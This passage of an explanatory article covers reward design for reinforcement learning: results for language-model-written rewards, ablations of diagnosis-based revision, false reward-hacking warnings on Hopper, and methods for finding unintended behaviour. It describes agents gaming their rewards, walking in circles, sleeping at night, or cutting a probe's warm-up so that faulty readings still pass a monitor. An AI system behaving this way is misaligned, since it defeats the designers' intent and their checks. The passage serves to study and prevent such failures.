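| Written by the model in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| Revised by the model after diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| Written by people | 100% | 29.2% | 63.1% |

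One of the rejected rewards for the door task gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The designer's loop calculation would have exposed this fault without any training. Other rewards failed because the model got the commands wrong, for instance by treating "turn left" as a move to the left. A ranking worked out by hand can miss such errors, because the person calculating it will probably assume that the code works as intended.

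Most of the improvement may have come from general advice rather than from a diagnosis of the particular reward. When the researchers gave the model only the success rate and average reward, the results fell to 68.6% in the door task and 11.5% in the corridor. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, but still no diagnosis, raised them to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter test, three language models had the same full instructions from the start, and revision brought no statistically reliable gain in any of six comparisons. Generating two rewards, keeping the better one and revising it twice without a diagnosis worked at least as well for the same number of calls and training attempts.

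The warnings could also do harm when the measure of success did not fit the task. The simulated runners Half-Cheetah and Hopper have no finishing line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well they ran. It warned of reward hacking after every trial, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, agents trained on the simulator's standard reward earned an average return of 882, compared with 525 for agents trained for the same number of attempts on the revised rewards.

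### Behaviour nobody wrote down

Knox and colleagues recommend checking whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Nobody can list everything a car might do. The review suggests that programs which generate critical traffic situations could be a first step towards automatic checks. In 2021, He and Dragan developed a related tool that searches for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. For the solar node, such a search might find a week of fog or a panel covered in snow.

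Training is a search for behaviour that earns a high return, and it often finds behaviour the designer overlooked. A designer can therefore train several agents in simulation, with different algorithms and for longer than seems necessary, and watch what they do. The designer then adds any odd schedule that earns a higher return than the good one to the table for the next version of the reward. *RDA* (2026) automates this process with a model that interprets images of the trained agent and revises the reward. It reports that the resulting agents follow the instructions more closely than agents trained on rewards written by people or by Eureka, but each candidate reward still needs a full round of training.

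Finding nothing odd in these trials is weak evidence of safety, because Pan and colleagues saw some failures only with larger networks or longer training. After installation, a monitor can at least check for known symptoms. An alarm triggered by an hour without a reading would expose the night-sleeping node on its first evening, whatever reward had caused this behaviour. It would miss a node that had learned to save charge by cutting short the warm-up of its moisture probe, because that node's readings would be wrong but still arrive on time.
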